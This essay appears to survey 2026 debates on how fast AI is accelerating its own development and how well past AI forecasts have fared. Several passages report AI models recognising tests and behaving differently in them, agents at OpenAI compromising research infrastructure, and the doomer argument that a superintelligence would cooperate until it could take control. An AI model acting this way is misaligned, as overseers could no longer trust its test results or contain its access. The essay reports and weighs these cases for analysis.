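Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave a far higher figure, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's first trial with programmers is a good reason to distrust such self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Even a real twelvefold gain would speed up research as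 a whole by much less if the speed of experiments limited progress.

The best outside evidence is METR's November 5 report on Anthropic, which gave METR 11 weeks of access to staff and internal data. Using an index that combines many benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Its best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI developing its own successors.

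If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore multiplies progress by about 1.7, which happens to match the figure from OpenAI's survey question and is well short of 12.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that one of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. The index covers only well-specified tasks. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion.

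Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are sensible, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the 80%. Anthropic has since stated in its share-offering filing that it has crossed its own warning line of two years of progress in one year.

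In November OpenAI published a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the fragment that actually came next)

A model that always gave the right fragment a 40% chance would have a loss of about 0.92, or about 0.76 if the chance were 47%. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-4's loss on the company's own code at about 0.91, and that of the model that began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76. OpenAI's chart shows the loss falling much faster in 2026 than in earlier years.

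But the curve is a poor guide to how much overall AI progress has sped up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models improved mainly through reasoning and later stages of training, which this measure misses. The recent fall therefore looks steep partly because the earlier one was so shallow. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments, and the sample it tests on is small, so Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artifact.

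The loss figures don't show what caused the improvement, either. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But it also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models, and thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

AI is very probably speeding up AI research by a useful amount, but nobody has shown that the condition for an explosion holds. If Anthropic continued at twice its old pace, its progress would be fast but steady. An explosion would require the next two years' worth of progress to take clearly less than one year, and the two years' worth after that to take even less time. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further gains in the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the investigation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards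 Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that a "naive extrapolation" leads to full recursive self-improvement in under a year, but one change of pace is very little to extrapolate from.

### A chain of long shots

A few weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, Marcus wrote the best-known attack on it, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He praises its aim of shaking people out of passivity but calls the scenario a work of fiction. He thinks its vivid detail makes it more persuasive than it should be. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail is one more thing that could turn out false.

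He illustrates this by supposing that the scenario depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance of happening on time. The chance that all eight happen on time is 0.05^8, or about one in 26 billion.

The result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which Marcus picked for illustration and called generous. At 50% each, the chance is one in 256, and at 80% it is about one in six. The steps also aren't independent, since an AI excellent at research would make most of the later inventions more likely. And a low probability for one detailed story is weak evidence against the general forecast, because AI could become uncontrollable in many other ways and in other years. Marcus's argument is sound when applied to dates, though, because every late step delays the steps that depend on it, so a scenario made of many steps tends to run late. He also notes that only one of the three forecasts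 in the scenario's appendix put the chance of superhuman coding by 2027 at 50% or more.

His complaint about mechanism is harder to answer. Each agent is far better than the last, but the scenario explains only vaguely how. Agent-2 improves by training on data that other copies of Agent-2 produce. Marcus replies that this works in mathematics and programming, but nobody knows how to make reliable practice data about the effects of a tariff or a drone war between India and Pakistan. That problem remains a serious obstacle to getting from an excellent AI programmer to a system that is better than people at nearly everything.

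Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, defended it in a May 2025 debate with Kapoor. He granted that slow progress was plausible but thought it much more likely that recent trends would continue. Nobody can describe future inventions in advance, so forecasters who required a full mechanism would never predict any. Still, a trend that has lasted a few years is weaker support than a mechanism would be, particularly for a forecast that the trend will soon steepen sharply.

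### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would be fatal whether it takes two years to build or twenty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start from the fact that developers grow an AI rather than design it part by part. Training adjusts billions of numbers, but nobody writes goals into them or can yet reliably read goals from them.

Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people only for leaving descendants, but people did not come to want descendants above all else. They came to like sugar and sex, which used to go along with having healthy children, and when technology allowed, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI that scores well in training may likewise pursue something that merely went along with high scores. The difference might stay hidden until the AI has options it never had in training.

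An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A superintelligence could therefore take control and use up what people need to live, without hating anyone, much as builders destroy an anthill. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody able to fix it. Tests on weaker systems can't show for certain how a system will behave once it is strong enough to take control.

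Marcus replies that no current model has a personality or drives in any deep sense, and that training models to follow instructions hasn't produced any. But a chess program has no desires and still blocks its opponent's plans, and an AI could do the same just by choosing actions that lead to a result.

Skeptics have a stronger case against the comparison with evolution. Evolution involved no foresight or inspection of the results, whereas developers can test a model, find bad behaviour and retrain it. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of human values, so their goals may be much closer to ours than an arbitrary goal would be.

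This reply depends on models behaving the same way outside tests as in them, and the evidence for that has weakened. METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study of 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of ability. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the setting looks fake. OpenAI expects this awareness to increase as its models improve. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker reassurance than it used to be, though none of this shows that the models have bad goals.

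Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make a strong case that developers can't verify what a superintelligence would want, but a weaker one that its goals would almost certainly leave no room for people. Goals that nobody chose exactly could still include much of what developers intended, and no experiment has yet shown how close the match must be to leave room for people.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject a different step, the one from intelligence, or capability, to power, the ability to change the world. A model may be capable of running an electricity grid, but it can't do so without access to the controls. Similarly, the most intelligent people don't generally rule countries. Power depends on money, legal authority and other people's cooperation, most of which someone has to grant. In this view, keeping AI safe mainly means deciding what each system may do, monitoring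 it and limiting the damage it can cause.

Doomers reply that people will grant AI a great deal of power because they benefit from doing so. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones, free of many ordinary rules, for fear of falling behind. Something milder is already happening at OpenAI, where each researcher in October ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour every day, which is 11 times as much as in May and too much for anyone to watch closely. In his debate with Lifland, Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in checking AI's work, while Lifland thought they would do so only briefly before AI took over the checking too.

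An AI may also take access that nobody gave it. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, around the time of the Hugging Face attack. Even if LeCun is right that the agents in that attack were only following instructions, they got into systems the owners meant to keep closed.

Breaking into servers is still very far from overpowering humanity. AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, and it would need factories and robots to do without people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would understand this and cooperate until it no longer needed anyone. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test, since an AI's cooperation would then not count as evidence for or against it.

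Skeptics also expect institutions to respond before things get out of hand. OpenAI reacted quickly after the July discovery, shutting down a service it used for training and pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it imposed tighter security on its Astra models, and the computing used on them fell by 59% within a week. But researchers shifted their research to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

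Governments have reacted less consistently. When Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump did not, The Indian Express reports. Institutions generally respond best to failures that are visible and leave time to learn. Skeptics expect AI failures to be of this kind, while doomers expect the early ones to look manageable and the last to come too fast for institutions to respond.

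### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei's hopeful forecast in "Machines of Loving Grace" also depends on how much intelligence can achieve in a world that moves slowly. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

His best argument starts from the claim that much of the progress in biology comes from a few powerful methods, such as cheap genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that relatively few scientists are responsible for them. Biologists had known about the bacterial system underlying CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize they could use it to edit genes. If good ideas go unused for that long because too few talented people are looking, millions of tireless researchers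 should find many more of them. The Erdős result of May 2026, which came from patiently trying approaches that others had dismissed, is an encouraging example, though mathematics is a much easier field to search.

Amodei himself lists several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and some data don't exist yet. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and clinical trials take time, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, so he predicts that progress will become roughly ten times faster, not a thousand times.

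Even a tenfold speedup is a lot to expect. If trials and approval take more than a tenth of the time between an idea and a treatment, and AI can't shorten them, no single treatment can arrive ten times sooner. But progress also depends on how many treatments are in development at once. If there were enough patients and doctors to test them, ten times as many good drugs in trials would mean ten times as many approvals a year, after the same initial wait.

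Better drugs would speed up clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Needing fewer patients wouldn't speed up trials much for a disease such as Alzheimer's, where doctors may have to wait years to see whether a treatment has slowed the decline. Smaller trials would also do little to reveal rare side effects, which show up only in large numbers of patients.

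Amodei accepts most of the obstacles that skeptics describe but disagrees with them about how much those obstacles matter. That makes his utopian forecast easier to argue with than most. In a much shorter essay, "The Intelligence Age", Altman predicted that triumphs such as fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering "all of physics" would eventually become commonplace, as Axios notes.

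### Are warnings of doom a form of advertising?

Some critics think both doomer and utopian forecasts mainly help to sell AI. In 2021 the technology historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims but presents them as threats instead of promises. A warning that a company's product might take over the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may pay more attention to that than to the danger.

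In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus applies a similar argument to doomers, who he says wanted to slow AI down but gave its makers free publicity. He thinks their warnings helped make the companies rich and persuaded the American government that it had to have the technology, even for war. He also fears that people will ignore the next warning if true AGI does arrive. He doesn't accuse most doomers of bad faith.

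He is probably right that talk of superintelligence helped companies raise money. Axios suggests that an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars "may have no choice but to promise paradise". It is hard to know how much the warnings helped beyond the companies' own promises and the products people were already using.

But advertising is a poor explanation for why people issue these warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would destroy much of the companies' value. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth.

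The motives of company leaders are harder to judge. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12, two months before Anthropic's share sale. Later that autumn, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press contrast this finding with his call in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hoped for a voluntary slowdown and asked for mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A leading company might gain from rules that hold back its rivals, and it gives up little by calling for a slowdown until it acts on that call. But no company can slow down alone without falling behind, so a sincere leader might behave in much the same way.

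Having a motive to say something doesn't make it false. A firm that sells flood insurance has a reason to exaggerate the danger of floods, but its motive doesn't affect whether the river will rise. People who dismiss the danger of AI have interests too. Huang opposed the slowdown while running a company that sold the chips, and writers who doubt AI have books and newsletters to sell.

A source's motives matter most when readers have only its word to rely on. METR has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate because it accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. But readers who want to check how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research still can't see the evidence that persuaded METR.

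## How do the camps forecast, and how have such methods fared?

Readers who can't see a forecaster's evidence can still ask how well the forecaster's method has worked before. Skeptics mostly look for similar cases in the past. Doomers and utopians mostly extend trends or reason from a theory of how intelligence works, and some write detailed scenarios.

### Similar past cases

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy, so they expect AI to take decades too. Forecasters can use this method without a theory of how AI works, and it helps them avoid the common mistake of assuming that the new case is special. But it works only if there are enough past cases and they resemble the new one in the ways that matter.

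Forecasters have no rule for choosing a reference class. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, but it is also software, which can spread within a few years. If doomers are right, AI may be more like the arrival of a new intelligent species, and the arrival of the most recent one, humans, harmed many other large animals.

Enthusiasts also use reference classes. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an example. He noticed that transistors per chip, hard disk size and network capacity had all grown exponentially, so he put AI in the same class and expected it to grow exponentially too.

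Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing such patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, does well on this test because it seems to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of a great catastrophe. The 40-year wait for electricity to transform factories seems less robust, since easier finance or earlier power lines might have shortened it.

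### Trends that bend

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how something has changed and assumes the change will continue. This can work even if nobody understands the cause, as Moore's law did for decades, but it fails when the cause stops operating.

Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling. If something starts at 1 and at first roughly doubles every year, its size after *t* years is

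size = ceiling / (1 + (ceiling − 1) × 2^(−*t*))

A quantity that starts at 1 and grows along a logistic curve, almost doubling each year at first, reaches 7.5 after three years if its ceiling is 100 and 8.0 if its ceiling is 10,000. Few real measurements are precise enough to tell those apart. After ten years, the sizes are 91 and 929. Skeptics are almost certainly right that AI progress must level off eventually, but early data are of very little help in predicting when.

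Skeptics can also predict too early that growth will level off. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a physicist who has fitted S-curves to many things, estimated that internet use would level off at around 72% of people. It has since reached about 92% in the United States (Fisher and Severini 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*), though Modis had said his number was only a rough illustration. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but thinks a new one takes over each time, so overall progress keeps accelerating.

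People have expected this kind of acceleration for a long time. The American historian Henry Adams extended the pattern of growth in coal production to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Sometimes a forecaster gets the existing trend wrong before extrapolating it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed a year every year. The programmer Dan Luu, in *futurist predictions*, found that life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

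### Theories and scenarios

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is a causal model, meaning a forecast based on how something works. Such a model can predict an event with no precedent, which a trend or a reference class can't do. But it may be right about the direction of change without indicating when the change will happen.

Good's best guess slipped by about 15 years between 1959 and 1970, though his argument had barely changed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

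Dates are especially hard to predict when progress needs new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", work that money and effort will finish. People can predict grind fairly well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its great age as a hint that a proof wasn't close. No proof came for 14 years, until Claude and Alpöge completed one in November 2026, as Techno-Science reported. In mathematics, at least, AI companies can now get some insights by paying for more computing. Forecasts based on spending are therefore more reasonable there than they were in 2012, but not in fields where testing an idea is slow or expensive.

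A scenario, such as *AI 2027*, turns a theory into a story with dates and characters. Writing one forces the author to say what would have to happen and in what order, which can expose a gap in the reasoning. But as Marcus complained, added details make a story more persuasive but less probable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI accident will lead a major government to halt the largest training runs by 2032. The table adds details one at a time.

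| Detail added | Chance of the detail, given those above it | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| An accident leads to a halt by 2032 | 20% | 20% |
| The accident is a cyberattack by AI agents | 50% | 10% |
| The government is the American one | 60% | 6% |
| It happens in 2029 | 25% | 1.5% |

Many readers would find the last version more convincing because it is easier to picture and explains more, although it is 13 times less likely than the first. But its low probability is no reason to doubt the 20% estimate, which also covers every other way an accident could lead to a halt.

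### The first AI boom

Skeptics' favourite reference class is AI's own past. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources to see what people had predicted. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have often exaggerated that hype.

The most famous example comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found the line in a text from 1960, though writers usually date it to 1965. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

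That reading is a little generous, because "any work" is a claim about capability, and it was plainly false by 1980. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. But his list of safer jobs has proved much more accurate than his date for machines doing any work. He also separated what machines could do from what employers would use them for, a distinction Narayanan and Kapoor rely on today.

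Another well-known quotation may be false. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied having said it. The article contained errors. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that a robot named Shakey, which could barely travel down a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months. Minsky was certainly optimistic, though. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

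Many computer scientists expected human-level AI to take longer than Simon and Minsky predicted. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% thought computers would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The survey came late in the boom, when some of the early excitement had probably worn off.

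There were also good skeptics at the time. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, debated Minsky and fellow AI pioneer John McCarthy in 1961 and was not persuaded. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, gave a fair description of a neural network at the same event when he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which no single part had a simple job.

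The fullest criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that people rely on context and unconscious recognition, which programs following explicit rules could not match. Muehlhauser had expected a weak argument but concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct about 1960s methods, and for roughly the right reasons.

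But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Today's language models run on digital computers and handle context and ambiguity well, because they learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. LeCun's and Marcus's criticisms of language models could likewise be right about the method they address but a poor guide to what the next one will do.

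### AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse after a boom. In 1966 an American committee reported that no machine could yet translate general scientific text, and the government stopped paying for the research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for the British government, which then ended support for AI at all but two universities. A central problem was that possibilities multiply at every step. A program that considers ten options at each step faces 100 possibilities after two steps but ten billion after ten, so methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones.

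Historians disagree about how long this winter lasted. In one account, 1975 to 1985 was a boom driven by expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. An expert system that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, before the market for much of its specialised hardware and software collapsed.

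Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mostly about useful, narrow products rather than human-level AI. A project that collected old forecasts found only three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with expert systems. In 1984, senior researchers were already warning against excess at a panel discussion that introduced the term "AI winter".

So "AI has always been overhyped" rests on very few cases. A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace gives a rough idea of how little they can tell us:

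chance of success next time = (past successes + 1) / (past cases + 2)

If both booms count as failures, the chance that a third succeeds is one in four. If only the first boom was about human-level AI, the chance is one in three. The rule assumes that every rate of success was equally likely to begin with, which is debatable, and it uses no information about today's models. But it would take many more failed booms to justify near certainty that this one will fail too.

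### Dismissals that failed

Enthusiasts also cite failed forecasts, in their case those made by skeptics. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting useful power from splitting atoms "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran nine years later. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, which used far more energy than it released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better one.

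In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in Newsweek that online shopping and electronic newspapers would not amount to much, despite having used computer networks for years. One of his reasons was that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money, a problem engineers soon fixed. His complaint that the internet mixed good information with rubbish has held up far better. Armstrong and Sotala open their discussion of predictions with a Boeing engineer who supposedly said that nobody would ever build a plane that held more than ten people.

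These stories are memorable because the forecasts failed. If experts made 1,000 forecasts and 90% came true, a writer could still pick five of the 100 failures for an entertaining article about foolish experts, or pick from the 900 successes to show that experts were brilliant. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a later review, Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on examples of this kind. A fair test requires choosing the forecasts before checking how they turned out.

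### Scoring whole lists

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technical experts to rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and averaged the ratings.

Others have scored Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong recruited nine volunteers to judge 172 predictions about 2009, while a separate group made its own assessment. A later project had 34 volunteers judge his predictions about 2019, with results that appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

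In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) describes a study he commissioned of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction, not for having been right about the future. The researchers used only predictions from their nonfiction, most of them for at least 30 years ahead.

| Forecasts | Share judged right |
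|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967, for 2000 | About 45% |
| Kurzweil, 1999, for 2009 | 42% (first group) or 30% (second group) |
| Kurzweil, 1999, for 2019 | 24% |
| Asimov and Clarke | About half each |
| Heinlein | About 35% |

The Kurzweil figures include predictions that the judges called "weakly true". Kurzweil's own count for 2009 was 102 right out of 108.

A hit rate means little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. Hit rates also depend on the scoring. Admirers had cited a different list of Kurzweil's predictions as evidence of 86% accuracy, but Luu checked that list and judged 7% of the predictions correct.

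The forecasters' confidence is easier to criticise than their accuracy. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) concludes that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90% to 95% of their list to come true. Getting 45% right is respectable for bold forecasts made 33 years ahead, but anyone who planned around their stated confidence would have gone badly wrong.

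Accuracy also varied by field. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, far more than in other fields. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, found that they had expected too much of materials, transport and medicine, and too little only of electronics. AI depends on computing, so these results favour the enthusiasts' forecasts of capability much more than their forecasts of cures and abundance, which need progress in the fields where Kahn and Wiener did badly.

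Other studies disagree about how accurate long-range forecasts are in general. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) called the accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 "respectably high". *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of American predictions from those decades had come true or were on the way to doing so.

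Wise's other two findings matter more for AI. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a skeptic can't treat "not much will happen" as the safe default. People were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than at predicting the technology itself.

The historian Jill Lepore found a similar pattern in a 1968 book of forecasts for 2018. Most of the machines the contributors expected now exist, but most have had consequences very different from those the contributors foresaw, as The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) recounts. One contributor was Pierce, the doubter of 1961, who wrote about sending pictures and text and controlling computers from a distance. Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* is that educated opinion usually underestimates what will become possible,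 that futurists do better but tend to be too early, and that nobody has shown much ability to predict social consequences.

Luu thinks the best forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, while the worst apply one big idea to everything. His evidence is weak because he chose his successful forecasters from memory, but his warning against relying on one big idea is a good one. It applies to Kurzweil's accelerating returns and to a skeptic who calls every new result hype.

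### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, drawn from a collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Fifteen of the dates had already passed without it. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to excite people but usually too far off for the forecaster to be embarrassed if it doesn't arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

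That last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in a spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil and Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them, clear differences appeared:

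| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each group is small, and Muehlhauser warns that the collection is not representative. About 70% of the individual forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, one close circle of futurists or a single series of interviews. "AI is always 20 years away" may describe those people better than researchers in general. It also fits today's forecasters less well, because many of them give dates that are only a few years away and can soon be checked.

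### Temperament and interest

If the evidence is this thin, people's forecasts may depend largely on who they are. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that the dispute over AGI depends on three questions that science can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and whether technical progress will speed up, hold steady or stall. They think people answer these questions from their general beliefs about history and technology.

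This is right about the choice between reference classes, since no experiment can show whether AI is more like electricity or a new species. But some of the dispute has turned out to be technical. Fisher and Severini cite Acemoglu's worry that a model trained on human behaviour won't do better than people. The 2026 results in mathematics resolved that worry, at least for that field.

Skeptics also think the case for transformation carries a heavy burden of proof, partly because it requires exponential progress to continue. That progress doesn't have to continue for very long, because an S-curve that levels off well above human ability would be enough for both the doomer and utopian forecasts.

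Temperament probably does more to explain whether people expect good or bad results from AI than how powerful they expect it to be. Hinton has said that utopians and pessimists differ mainly in mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". He and LeCun shared a Turing Award and know the technology about equally well, but only Hinton fears it.

Fear of death doesn't explain much about AI forecasts, despite a popular theory that it leads forecasters to predict AI will arrive just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala tested the theory on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

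There is better evidence that money influences forecasts. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, recalled that when funding was scarce, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The table of predictions also fits this explanation, because AGI researchers, who had the most to gain from interest in AGI, gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. But people who think AGI is near are also more likely to choose to work on it, so either explanation could account for the earlier dates.

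The investor Marc Andreessen, who has a large financial stake in AI, divides those who warn of its dangers into naive ideologues and opportunists who want rules that keep out competitors. Skeptics have incentives as well. Fisher and Severini describe an academic culture that dismisses questions about the distant future and in which a professor risks more by taking superintelligence seriously than by ignoring it. They think this left the subject mostly to people in the technology industry.

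Belief in a forecast can also affect whether it comes true. The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superintelligent machines would be so great that people would do anything to build them first. Investors who expect AGI soon pay for the chips and researchers that make it more likely.

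## Whose predictions about AI have come true?

Many forecasts made since 2020 name both a number and a date, so they are easier to check than Good's or Simon's. Most forecasters, including people with excellent records on other subjects, underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and politics have more often been too dramatic.

### Putting a number on a mistake

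The Brier score is a penalty that grows with the distance between a forecaster's probability and what happened:

penalty = (probability − outcome)^2

The penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd admits that he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. AI did so in 2026, so his penalty is (0.07 − 1)^2, or 0.86. A forecast of 50% would have received 0.25. If AI hadn't solved one by then, Todd's penalty would have been 0.005.

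Forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 7% chance expects an average penalty of about 0.07 for saying 7% and 0.25 for saying 50%. But events with a 7% chance happen 7% of the time, so one bad score may be bad luck, and measuring skill requires an average over many questions.

The same belief can also score well or badly depending on the question's deadline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a repeated survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast gets a penalty of only 0.16. But a steady yearly chance that reaches 60% over 15 years gives 11.5% over the first two, and a forecast of 11.5% by 2027 would have received a penalty of 0.78.

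### Too slow about what AI could do

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions) and experts on particular threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which have been settled.

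Superforecasters and experts predicted when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached it in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. If we treat this as a yes-or-no question, the penalties are 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, so both groups were very wrong, though the experts were less so. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

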